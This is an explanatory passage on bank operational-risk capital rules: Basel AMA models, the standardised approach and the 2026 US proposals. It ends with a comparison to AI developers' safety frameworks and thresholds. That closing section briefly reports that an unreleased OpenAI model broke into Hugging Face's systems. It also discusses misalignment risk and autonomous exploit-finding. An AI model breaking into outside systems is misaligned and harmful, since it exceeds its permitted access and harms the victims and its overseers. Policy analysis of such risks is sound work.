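|---|---|---|---|
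| Australia | 16% | 27% | 50% |
| Europe | 36% | 38% | 64% |
| Japan | 15% | Not used | 84% |
| North America | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| All AMA banks | 31% | 37% | 55% |

Only ten banks gave a direct weight to the fourth input, business environment and internal control factors, and its median contribution was 11%. Four banks based their models entirely on scenarios. Some banks also capped the size of the losses or scenarios that could enter the calculation, and the Committee told them to justify this because it significantly affected capital.

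A Japanese bank's figure came mostly from its managers' opinions about possible losses and a North American bank's largely from records of past losses, yet both counted as the 99.9% loss quantile.

### Capital relative to income

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses totalling €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up almost 30% of that total. The Committee collected loss and capital data at the same time, from 121 banks in 17 countries, including many that used the simpler approaches.

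The next table compares the operational-risk capital requirements of AMA banks and other banks. It divides each bank's requirement by its gross income and, separately, by its number of losses of at least €100,000 in a year. All figures are medians.

| Region | Capital / income, AMA | Capital / income, others | Capital per large loss, AMA | Capital per large loss, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.8% | 13.9% | €21.1 million | €30.8 million |
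| Europe | 10.7% | 12.1% | €12.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Japan | 12.4% | 14.6% | €87.0 million | €213.7 million |
| North America | 11.6% | 13.1% | €15.4 million | €21.1 million |
| All banks | 10.8% | 12.8% | €16.9 million | €28.9 million |

The median AMA bank needed operational-risk capital equal to 10.8% of its annual gross income, compared with 12.8% for the median among other banks. The AMA figures were also more spread out, with the middle half of banks between 8.4% and 13.8%, compared with 11.3% to 15.0% for the others.

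The 10.8% is not comparable with the 15% in the basic indicator approach, because the Committee divided capital by income for 2007 alone, whereas the rules used a three-year average. Even banks on the simpler approaches had only 12.8% on the Committee's measure. Although AMA banks had less capital than other banks relative to income, in North America they had more relative to total assets. The data mostly end in 2007 or early 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

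### Differences in risk

The AMA was meant to give banks with different risks different figures, and the Basel Committee found real differences between regions. Relative to their size, Japanese banks recorded far fewer losses of €20,000 or more than banks elsewhere, and North American banks recorded more, although the distribution of loss sizes was fairly consistent across regions. The differences in the number of losses may also explain some of the differences in method, because a bank with few losses of its own has to rely more on scenarios.

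But differences in risk do not explain why AMA banks had less capital relative to their income. Counting only losses of at least €20,000, the median AMA bank lost about €197,000 a year per €1 billion of assets, while the median for other banks was about €117,000. On that evidence, AMA banks should have needed more capital. Part of the gap may arise because AMA banks had been recording losses more carefully and would have missed fewer of them. Incomplete records also distort the comparison of capital per large loss, because a bank that misses some losses appears to have more capital for each one.

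Japanese AMA banks had about seven times as much capital per large loss as European ones, but only slightly more relative to income. Across regions, capital therefore tracked the size of banks' business more closely than their recorded losses. Banks may have used scenarios to correct for loss records that were low by chance, or managers and supervisors may have had a rough idea of a reasonable figure and adjusted the models until they produced it.

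Later figures show an even larger gap between countries. *Bank capital for operational risk*, a 2015 paper by Mark Ames, Til Schuermann and Hal Scott, uses the published accounts of 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks. Operational risk rose from an average of 9% of their risk-weighted assets in 2008 to 13% in 2012. At eight large American banks in mid-2014, the median was 24%, with a range of 16% to 32%.

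American banks did face unusually large legal costs. Ames and colleagues report that US regulators imposed fines and penalties on financial institutions of $31.3 billion in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. Even so, they think it less likely that American banks had about twice the operational risk than that their approved models were much more conservative. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank that makes few loans has a high share of operational risk whatever model it uses. State Street, which had the highest share of the eight, mainly looks after securities for other investors.

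### Defensible choices

The Basel Committee acknowledged in its survey report that banks with similar risks could end up with different capital because they used different models. The Committee measured the effect of only one modelling choice, the assumed dependence between units. At the median AMA bank, this assumption raised capital by 8.3% compared with treating the units as independent, and lowered it by 22.4% compared with adding the units' figures. As a rough illustration combining the two medians, a bank that needed €100 million if its units were independent would need about €108 million under typical assumptions and about €140 million if it added the figures.

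Dutta and Perry had found that the choice of severity distribution could matter far more, and even a bank that had chosen one could get very different capital figures from it. Ames and colleagues describe an American bank that fitted a lognormal distribution to one unit's losses and found that parameters implying capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion fitted almost equally well.

How a bank classified a single loss could change its capital estimate. Several banks paid large penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in loans and other contracts. A bank could reasonably record such a penalty as internal fraud or as an improper business practice. Ames and colleagues observe that a large new loss may have no noticeable effect on the capital estimate if it falls in one category, but increase it enormously if it falls in another.

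Other banks' losses had a similar effect. The ORX consortium told its members the region, business line and event type of each loss, but not which bank had suffered it or what had happened. A bank that had never helped set LIBOR might therefore have LIBOR penalties in its data, but be unable to identify them and so have no argument for leaving them out. GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk* gives the example of Commerzbank, a German bank that attributed a fall in its capital ratio to other banks' new losses in external databases. Two banks with the same risks could get different results because they used different databases or filtered them differently.

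Supervisors added to the variation between banks' models. Ames and colleagues say that European supervisors accepted more expert judgement than American ones, who wanted models based on recorded losses. Several large European banks had also reduced their capital to reflect insurance, but Ames and colleagues knew of no American bank that had managed to do so.

It is hard to say how much of the total variation came from these choices. The cleanest test would be to give every bank the same losses and compare the results. The Basel Committee did something like this for market risk in 2013, when it asked 15 banks to calculate capital for identical hypothetical portfolios. The highest answers were two to three times the lowest. For operational risk, Ames and colleagues cite earlier work that found tenfold and even twentyfold ranges. Those ranges date from 2005 and 2006, when few banks had approved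 models, so they are weaker evidence about the AMA in use than the 2013 exercise is about market-risk models.

### Choices that lower capital

Banks also had a reason to prefer whichever defensible choice gave the lowest capital figure. If three distributions fit a bank's losses equally well, its modellers could pick the one with the lightest tail and still report honestly how well it fit. A supervisor who read only that report would see nothing wrong.

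The lower capital of AMA banks is consistent with this, but it has another explanation. In most countries banks chose whether to apply for the AMA, and a bank whose model produced a higher figure than the simple formula had little reason to apply. AMA banks would then have lower capital on average even if every model were unbiased. In the United States the largest banks had to use the AMA, which may be one reason American figures were so high later.

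Comparing scenarios is more suggestive, because they affected the capital requirement of AMA banks but not of the others. For every €10 billion of income, the median AMA bank's scenarios implied 6.4 losses a year above €1 million, fewer than the 8.2 in the records. At the median bank using a simpler approach, the scenarios implied 9.9 such losses and the records contained only 2.9. So managers gave more pessimistic answers where doing so did not raise their bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee's more innocent interpretation was that AMA banks had better systems for both scenarios and loss records. It also warned that the figures varied too widely between banks for the difference to be clearly significant.

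According to Ames and colleagues, American supervisors worried that banks would make their scenarios too mild and rate their own controls too highly. Banks widely believed that supervisors would let these inputs increase required capital but never reduce it. This protected the capital figure from manipulation, but it also meant that a bank got no credit for improving its controls after a scandal. Its required capital would usually rise, because its data now included the loss.

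None of this evidence shows that a bank chose a model in order to reduce its capital requirement. Banks had a strong incentive and the opportunity to do so, but an outsider who saw a low figure could not tell whether it came from lower risk, a reasonable assumption or a convenient one. This was a serious problem for a rule meant to make banks comparable.

### The 2016 decision

In October 2014 the Basel Committee proposed replacing only the two simpler approaches, not the AMA, as KPMG's *BCBS Consultation on the Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) recounts. It was also reviewing banks' models and the capital they produced, and by the time it published its next proposal, on 4 March 2016, it had decided to remove the AMA as well.

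The Committee was also restricting models elsewhere. *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, a comment piece on the trade website Risk.net, describes the Committee's proposals to put a floor under modelled capital requirements and to make every bank calculate market risk with a standard formula, at least as a fallback. The piece predicted that the Committee would restrict the AMA next.

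The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made risk-weighted assets more variable and reduced confidence in capital ratios. The Committee's accompanying press release (2016) called operational-risk modelling "unduly complex" for regulatory purposes and said the AMA had left some banks with too little capital.

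Disagreement between models reduces confidence in banks' capital ratios. Suppose two banks each have €30 billion of capital and €250 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit and market risk. One bank's model gives an operational-risk requirement of €2 billion, which adds €25 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10.9%. The other bank's model gives €4 billion, which adds €50 billion, so its ratio is 10%. An investor would normally conclude that the first bank is safer, but can't if the difference might come entirely from the choice of distribution. The investor then also has reason to doubt the ratios of other banks that use such models.

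The Committee complained that capital was too low at some banks, while Ames and colleagues worried that it kept rising. Both complaints can be true, because a model fitted to the years before 2008 could badly underestimate the lawsuits that followed, and its estimate could jump once those lawsuits entered the data. The capital requirement would then rise after the losses had already reduced the bank's capital.

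The Committee said it did not aim to raise capital significantly overall and expected little change for most banks. Its secretary general, William Coen, said banks would still have to collect loss records (*Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, also on Risk.net).

### Could supervisors have narrowed the methods instead?

Some practitioners thought that supervisors could have kept the models but allowed less variety. Ames and colleagues had made detailed proposals for this a year before the Committee's announcement. They had a stake in the matter, since Ames and Schuermann worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Scott worked on the paper as part of his consulting for State Street. But their proposals directly address the models' main weakness.

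One proposal was for regulators to set the shape of the tail for each event type, using data from all the banks they supervise. Each bank would still estimate how often its losses occurred and scale the distribution to its own business. This would make the capital figure much steadier. If the regulator of the imaginary bank with 250 losses fixes the tail index at 1, the bank's capital is €500 million, and another €50 million loss raises it to only €502 million, because the loss changes the estimated frequency but not the tail. When the bank estimated the index itself, the same loss raised the figure to about €660 million.

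The regulator could still fix the index at the wrong value. If it chose 0.88 when the right value was 1, every bank like this one would have to hold about €2 billion, four times the right amount. The banks' figures would be comparable but all wrong in the same direction. The regulator would have far more data than any one bank, which makes a large error less likely if the banks have similar tails. Ames and colleagues think similar tails are more plausible for lawsuits than for processing errors, which depend on each bank's products.

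Another proposal was to have banks estimate a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and multiply it by a number set by regulators. By the single-loss approximation, the imaginary bank would then estimate roughly the one-in-500 loss instead of the one-in-25,000 loss. The highest likely estimate would be about 4.5 times the lowest instead of 12 times. But the right multiplier also depends on the tail. It is about 50 if the index is 1 and about 130 if the index is 0.8, so by setting the multiplier the regulator would again be choosing the tail, though less openly.

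Supervisors had already tried weaker ways to bring the models closer together. In its 2009 survey report, the Basel Committee asked for more consistent treatment of legal losses, recoveries, units of measure and dependence. It did not ask for this with severity distributions, where it thought broad convergence might be neither achievable nor desirable. The Committee issued guidelines on governance, data and modelling in 2011, but nearly five years later it cited the wide range of practice as a reason for ending the AMA.

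The American guidance of June 2014 went further on some points. The Federal Reserve set the latest date by which a bank had to count a legal loss, on which banks had differed in the 2008 survey. A bank that left any of its own losses out of its model also had to show examiners the figure with those losses included. But the guidance stated that the AMA "does not prescribe any specific approach", and banks could still choose their severity distributions and the weights of the four inputs. The guidance had been in force for less than two years when the Committee proposed to abolish the AMA, so its effect on the models is hard to judge.

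It also applied only in the United States, and an international standard needed supervisors to agree as well as banks. If American supervisors make their banks' models more alike and more conservative while European supervisors continue to accept expert judgement, the American models become less like those in Europe.

The attempts of 2011 and 2014 therefore show that advice was not enough. They do not show that a prescribed tail would have failed, because supervisors never prescribed one. Ames and colleagues suggested that American regulators first test fixed parameters and lower quantiles on the data they already held. They wrote that if the models remained unstable even then, this would cast further doubt on the whole strategy. Even if the test had succeeded, a bank with a prescribed tail could no longer have used its own largest losses to argue that its tail was different, and distinguishing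 banks with different tails was one of the main reasons for allowing models.

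## The formula that replaced the models

Under the new standardised approach, a bank applies a set of percentages to a measure of its size and, in some countries, raises or lowers the result according to its own losses over the past ten years. The bank does not estimate a 99.9% quantile of its losses, and the formula uses no units of measure, severity distributions or copulas.

### Measuring the size of the business

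The formula measures a bank's size by its business indicator, which the bank calculates from its financial statements. The table shows the indicator's three parts for a hypothetical bank with an indicator of €10 billion. Each amount is a three-year average.

| Part | What counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, leases and dividends | Net interest income, up to 2.25% of interest-earning assets, plus dividends | €5.5 billion |
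| Services | The larger of fee income and fee expenses, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expenses | €3.5 billion |
| Financial | Net gains or losses on trading and on other financial assets, ignoring the minus sign | €1.0 billion |

This bank earns €6 billion of net interest on €240 billion of assets, but the cap limits the amount counted to €5.4 billion. Dividends add the other €0.1 billion. The bank also receives €3 billion in fees and pays out €1 billion. Basel II's gross income would have included only the €2 billion difference, but the business indicator includes the full €3 billion.

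The financial part corrects another weakness of gross income. Suppose the bank gains €1 billion from trading in one year, loses €1 billion in the next and gains €400 million in the third. Under Basel II's basic indicator approach, the trading loss would have reduced the bank's income and therefore its capital requirement, although a trading loss is no evidence of better controls. The new formula counts the loss as a gain, so the three-year average is €800 million. Gains and losses on the bank's other financial assets add €200 million.

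Operational losses can also raise the indicator, because fines, settlements and similar costs count as other operating expenses. Even these accounting items left some room for interpretation. A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee had to clarify in March 2026 how banks should treat rental income from investment properties.

The percentages work like income tax brackets. A bank pays 12% on the first €1 billion of its business indicator, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. The result is the business indicator component. For the €10 billion bank it is

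$$1\times 12\%+9\times 15\%=€1.47\text{ billion}$$

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank with an indicator of €35 billion has a component of €5.37 billion. The rising percentages imply that operational risk grows somewhat faster than the business.

### Adjusting for past losses

The second half of the formula compares the bank's size with its losses. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years, after recoveries. The internal loss multiplier is

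$$ILM=\ln\left(e-1+\left(\frac{LC}{BIC}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

where $LC$ is the loss component, $BIC$ is the business indicator component and $e$ is about 2.718. The capital requirement is the business indicator component times this multiplier.

If the two components are equal, the expression in brackets is $e$ and the multiplier is 1. For the €10 billion bank this happens when losses average €98 million a year, or about 1% of the business indicator. The next table shows the same bank with different loss records.

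| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €50 million | €0.75 billion | 0.83 | €1.23 billion |
| €98 million | €1.47 billion | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €150 million | €2.25 billion | 1.14 | €1.67 billion |
| €300 million | €4.50 billion | 1.43 | €2.10 billion |

The logarithm and the power of 0.8 reduce the effect of losses. A bank with six times the losses of another bank of the same size needs only about 70% more capital. A bank with no losses still needs capital equal to 54% of its business indicator component. The multiplier has no upper limit, but it would be only about 2.1 for a bank whose loss component was ten times its business indicator component.

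The mix of losses makes no difference to the capital requirement. Suppose one bank suffers 5,000 card frauds of €30,000 every year, while another loses nothing for nine years and then pays €1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit in the tenth. Both have average annual losses of €150 million, so if each has a business indicator of €10 billion, each needs €1.67 billion of capital. An AMA model would have put the frauds and the lawsuit in separate units and would probably have given the second bank a much heavier tail.

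The formula combines unlike losses by first adding up the money. A bank does not have to estimate whether lawsuits and system failures tend to coincide, and it can't claim a diversification credit. Of the AMA's four inputs, only the bank's own losses remain. Managers' scenarios no longer raise or lower the requirement, and a better fraud filter lowers it only once the filter has reduced the bank's losses. The AMA's separate deduction for insurance is also gone, so a policy lowers the requirement only once the insurer has paid a claim.

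### Keeping the loss records honest

Because past losses affect capital, the Basel Committee kept detailed rules on how to record them. A bank needs ten years of good data, or at least five when it first adopts the approach. If it has less than five, it normally ignores its losses and uses a multiplier of 1. A bank with few losses then gets no discount, so it has a reason to improve its records. A bank with heavy losses might prefer to have no usable records, so the Committee lets supervisors impose a multiplier above 1 on a bank whose data fall short.

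Banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less also use a multiplier of 1, unless their supervisor decides otherwise.

A bank may ask to leave out a loss that is no longer relevant to its risks, for example because it has sold the business that incurred it. The Basel Committee wants such exclusions to be rare. It suggests, for example, that the loss should exceed 5% of the bank's average losses and have been in the data for at least three years, though the waiting period does not apply to losses from businesses the bank has sold. The bank also has to show that the same thing could not happen elsewhere in its operations, and to publish the number and total amount of its exclusions.

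A bank that buys another must include that bank's losses from the ten years before the purchase. Otherwise it could buy a business with a history of heavy losses and leave them out of its own record.

Banks with an indicator above €1 billion must also publish their losses for each of the ten years, and every bank must publish the items that make up its indicator. An investor can therefore largely reproduce the calculation, which was impossible with an AMA model.

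### Countries that ignore past losses

The Basel Committee let national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, and the European Union and the United Kingdom both did so. Their rules make the capital requirement equal to the business indicator component, so the €10 billion bank needs €1.47 billion whether it loses €50 million a year or €300 million. The EU's stated reasons were simplicity and equal treatment of banks in its member states.

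Australia also leaves out past losses, while Canada includes them, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Where a country ignores losses, the Basel standard still requires its larger banks to publish them.

The starting dates differ too. Australia and Canada began in early 2023 and the EU in January 2025. ORX's *How will CRR3 reshape Pillar 1 capital in the EU* explains that the United Kingdom postponed its start until 2027, partly because American plans were unclear. Wherever the new rules take effect, banks can no longer use the AMA to calculate their minimum requirement, but they can still use a model to manage their own risks.

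These choices make it harder to compare banks across countries, which the formula was supposed to make possible again. Suppose two identical banks have indicators of €10 billion and average losses of €50 million. The one in a country that uses the full formula needs €1.23 billion in capital, and the one in a country that ignores losses needs €1.47 billion. If average losses are €150 million instead, the first bank needs more than the second. But an investor can see exactly where the difference comes from and remove it with a few minutes' arithmetic.

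With the multiplier fixed at 1, the new approach is also close to Basel II's basic indicator approach, which the AMA was meant to improve on. The basic indicator approach required 15% of gross income, and the new formula requires 14.7% of the €10 billion bank's business indicator. The business indicator is a better measure of size than gross income, but the requirement again depends almost entirely on size.

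### The American proposals

The United States has tried twice to adopt the new approach. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) share responsibility for bank capital rules. They sort large banks into four categories, and only banks in Categories I and II, the largest and most international, had to use the AMA.

In July 2023 the agencies proposed a standardised formula for all four categories, as Federal Financial Analytics' *Operational Risk-Based Capital Standards* describes. The formula would have used ten years of losses, but its multiplier could not fall below 1, so a bank's loss record could raise its requirement but not reduce it. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, estimated that operational-risk requirements could double for the affected banks, and doubted whether this would make them more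 resilient.

Federal Financial Analytics also objected that the formula was backward-looking. For loans and traded assets, the proposal based its assessment of banks on their current risks and what might happen to them, but for operational risk it relied on the past. The agencies justified this by saying that future losses were difficult to quantify.

The proposal provoked "significant backlash", according to the law firm Debevoise (2026), and on 19 March 2026 the agencies replaced it with a version that drops the multiplier. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* quotes the new proposal as setting operational risk-weighted assets at 12.5 times the business indicator component, with no adjustment for the bank's own losses. The indicator has two parts, one for interest business and one for non-interest business. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*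 notes that banks would average the indicator over three years to make it less volatile.

| | July 2023 proposal | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that must use it | Generally $100 billion of assets or more | Generally $700 billion of assets or more |
| Measure of size | Three years of income and expenses | Three-year business indicator, reduced for some activities |
| The bank's own past losses | Ten years, but could only raise the requirement | Not used |
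| AMA models | Abolished | Abolished |

If both proposals used Basel's percentages, a bank with an indicator of 10 billion and average losses of 150 million would have needed 1.67 billion under the first and 1.47 billion under the second. With average losses of 50 million, it would have needed 1.47 billion under both.

The reductions for some activities are an American addition. In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the agencies say they would lower the requirement for investment management, investment services and treasury services other than lending, because they have observed less operational risk in those activities. This would help banks such as State Street.

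American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* quotes Phillip Basil of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, as saying that the proposal "really misses the mark" given its original purpose. By contrast, four bank trade groups argued in a joint letter that banks would still hold too much capital against operational risk because the proposal overlaps with other capital rules (Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association, Financial Services Forum and Consumer Bankers Association, 2026). The Federal Reserve also sets extra capital requirements based on a test of how banks would fare in a severe recession. If that test includes operational losses, a bank may have to cover some of the same risk twice.

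The public comment period ended on 18 June 2026. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals on 21 July, so the United States had no final rule at that point and its largest banks still had to run AMA models. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that Category I and II banks calculate their requirements under two frameworks and must meet the stricter one. Only one framework uses the AMA, so a bank may maintain an elaborate model whose result does not affect its minimum capital requirement.

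### Three objections to the formula

Several researchers who had helped develop methods for the AMA studied the Committee's 2016 draft and wanted to keep the models. They objected that the formula was unstable, insensitive to risk and super-additive, meaning it could require more capital from a merged bank than from the separate banks combined. The final version differs from that draft but has all three properties to some extent.

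A bank's capital requirement can change even when its risk has not. Suppose the €10 billion bank loses €50 million in ordinary years and faces independent €1 billion lawsuits, on average one every 20 years. Its requirement depends on how many of those lawsuits happened to fall in the last ten years.

| Lawsuits in the last ten years | Chance | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | €1.23 billion |
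| One | 30% | €1.67 billion |
| Two | 8% | €1.98 billion |

The capital requirement rises by about €450 million just after the bank loses €1 billion in a lawsuit. Ten years later, the lawsuit drops out of the data and the requirement falls by the same amount, whether or not the bank has changed anything.

The new formula is still much steadier than many AMA models. One more €50 million loss raised the modelled capital of the imaginary bank with 250 losses by €160 million. Under the new formula, a bank whose multiplier is currently 1 needs about 44 cents of extra capital for each additional euro it loses. A supervisor can remove even this sensitivity by fixing the multiplier at 1.

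The Basel Committee gained some of this stability by making the formula less sensitive to risk. In the 2016 draft, the loss component was seven times average yearly losses, plus seven times the yearly average from events above €10 million, plus five times the yearly average from events above €100 million. It would have been €1.05 billion for the bank with 5,000 small frauds a year and €2.85 billion for the bank with the €1.5 billion lawsuit. The final formula gives both €2.25 billion. It depends less on a few very large losses, but it doesn't distinguish a bank with many small losses from a bank with one very large one.

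The third objection is that a merger can raise the total capital two banks need, even if nothing else changes. Suppose two banks each have an indicator of €10 billion, and one loses €150 million a year while the other loses €50 million. Separately they need €1.67 billion and €1.23 billion, or €2.90 billion together. If they merge, they need €2.98 billion. This is partly because only the first €1 billion of the merged bank's indicator gets the 12% rate, whereas previously each bank had its own first €1 billion. The rest of the increase comes from the shape of the multiplier, which lowers capital for a bank with below-normal losses by more than it raises capital for an equally large bank whose losses are above normal by the same amount.

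A merger can increase total risk when losses have very heavy tails, although one would usually expect it to spread risk and reduce the total. Requiring extra capital from a merged bank therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. But the formula would require it even if the tails were light, because it doesn't estimate how heavy they are.

The same researchers also criticised Operational Risk Capital-at-Risk, a model from which the Committee had developed the draft. It used banks' loss records to estimate their 99.9% loss quantiles. A formula whose percentages are based on such estimates can inherit their errors, although a regulator with data from many banks has more to work with than a single bank.

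Their alternative was a standardised AMA, in which banks would keep their own models but follow more uniform rules for building them. They reported support from practitioners and academics in Australia, Europe and the United States. Many of those practitioners worked with the models, so they knew them well but also had a reason to defend them. The proposal is much like the one Ames and colleagues made a year earlier, and it faces the same difficulty over whether the bank or the regulator should set the tail.

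### Do past losses predict future ones?

Using the multiplier makes sense only if a bank's past losses contain information that its size does not. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis, two Federal Reserve economists, tested this on American banks in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016). They used quantile regression, which predicts how bad a bank's losses could be in an unusually bad period, whereas ordinary regression predicts its average losses. Simple measures of past losses helped predict these severe losses, and measures of how often losses had occurred were especially useful.

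In a later paper, *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, Curti and Migueis (2023) controlled for a wide range of banks' financial characteristics to test whether past losses merely reflect the type of bank. They found that past losses still helped predict future ones. They think losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls, its culture and its willingness to take risks. In the journal version, they report that past losses are predictive for all seven event types.

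This is evidence against setting the multiplier to 1, as the EU and the United Kingdom do and the 2026 American proposal would. It does not show that Basel's multiplier uses past losses in the best way. If the frequency of losses is particularly informative, thousands of frauds may be a clearer warning than one huge lawsuit, but the multiplier depends only on the total amount lost. A statistical relationship across many banks also does not mean that one bank's ten-year record gives a precise estimate of its worst year.

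Migueis had also led analytical work on the new standardised approach and represented the Federal Reserve in the Basel Committee's working group on operational risk, according to his Risk.net author profile. He was therefore testing an idea behind a formula he had helped design. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, especially since outsiders can't easily get the confidential loss records needed to repeat such work.

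Supervisors can accept the finding and still prefer to ignore past losses. A multiplier based on past losses raises a bank's requirement after a disaster, when raising capital may be hardest, and it gives banks more to gain from winning disputes over which losses count. The drawback of ignoring losses is that a bank can no longer reduce its minimum capital by improving its controls, though it still has the ordinary incentive to avoid losing money.

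### The case for not measuring it at all

GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk* rejects both the models and their replacements. It calls the banks' modelled figures "a pure guess", and says most of them were quite close together but far too low for the fines and settlements that followed. The size of those payments depended on whether the victims were consumers or professional investors, which authority was involved, and whether the bank's managers fought or gave in. Some banks proved more prone to such trouble than others, but according to the article there was no way to predict which.

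Its main example is Bank of America, which paid enormous fines and settlements largely because it had bought the mortgage lender Countrywide for $2.5 billion. The new formula would have handled this only slightly better than the models did. Bank of America would have had to add Countrywide's business and last ten years of losses to its own, but most of the fines and settlements came after the purchase, so Countrywide's records would have been little help in predicting them.

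Operational risk can be predicted to some extent. Curti and Migueis found useful information in past losses, and a bank with hundreds of branches will suffer more fraud than a bank with two. The criticism that operational risk can't be predicted is stronger for the rare, very large losses that determine a 99.9% quantile. The size of a settlement can depend on decisions that a prosecutor has not yet made, and a bank can't infer those decisions from data on card fraud, however much it has.

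The American agencies' 2026 proposal gives a reason not to drop the requirement altogether. According to National Mortgage News, the agencies argue that some activities with operational risk, such as fee-based services, create few risk-weighted assets for credit or market risk. Without a separate charge, a bank could run a very large payments business with almost no minimum capital behind it. The regulator can use business volume to require some capital without claiming to know the size of that bank's one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

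The agencies still base the lower requirements for investment management and similar services on losses observed in those businesses. They would use loss records to compare kinds of business across the industry, where they have far more data, but would no longer use them to distinguish between banks in the same business.

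## How AI developers and laws now compare biological, cyber and autonomy risks

Bank regulators could combine unlike losses in one figure because they measured them all in money. Most AI developers set a separate limit for each dangerous capability and do not add up the results. Lawmakers in California and New York define a catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the value of the property lost. They use the size of a model and its developer to decide which companies the rules cover.

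### Separate thresholds

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and respond to any they find. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. One element they share is the capability threshold, a level of ability in a particular area at which the developer expects severe risk unless it adds safeguards.

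OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High for models that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier and Critical for models that could create new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

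In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the company's first Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating does not affect Astra's ratings in the other two areas. OpenAI's framework has no rule for deciding whether a model that is Critical in cybersecurity alone is more dangerous than one that is High in all three areas.

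Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers models that can replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Separate thresholds help a developer identify which danger it needs to address. A bank can use the same capital to absorb a loss from a fraud or a flood, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop a model from attacking a computer network. Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 directly, and it also offers the same model with stricter safeguards in the sensitive areas.

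Developers agree less about autonomy. OpenAI tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, which might make progress too fast for people to control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels for each area. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, says the latest version merges the danger of faster AI research with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic assesses the two separately. Each company decides where one risk ends and the next begins, as a bank does when it chooses its units of measure, so comparing companies by the number of thresholds crossed tells us little.

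### Just below the line

A threshold also discards information about how close a model came to it. For example, one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or expect twice its normal rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

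METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 determines whether the models count as having crossed the threshold, even though it is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate.

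On 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold as a company, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the second.

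The thresholds also change. Readers could have taken Anthropic's earlier wording on doubled progress to mean researchers' productivity, but in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that falls short of today's threshold might have crossed last year's, or the reverse.

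Anthropic has gone somewhat beyond yes-or-no answers. Since February 2026, its policy has required regular reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the first autonomy section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is still organised around conclusions in words, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The section also gives an overall assessment, but only of the one threat it covers. A reader can follow the argument and dispute each step, but can't add "low" to "very unlikely", or add either to a verdict on biological weapons.

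OpenAI's approach may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, OpenAI makes one judgement about whether all its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and has access to, but this does not produce a combined measure of the risks.

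### When the highest rating decided

OpenAI once used an overall rating for its models, under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if no category was above medium after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if none was above high.

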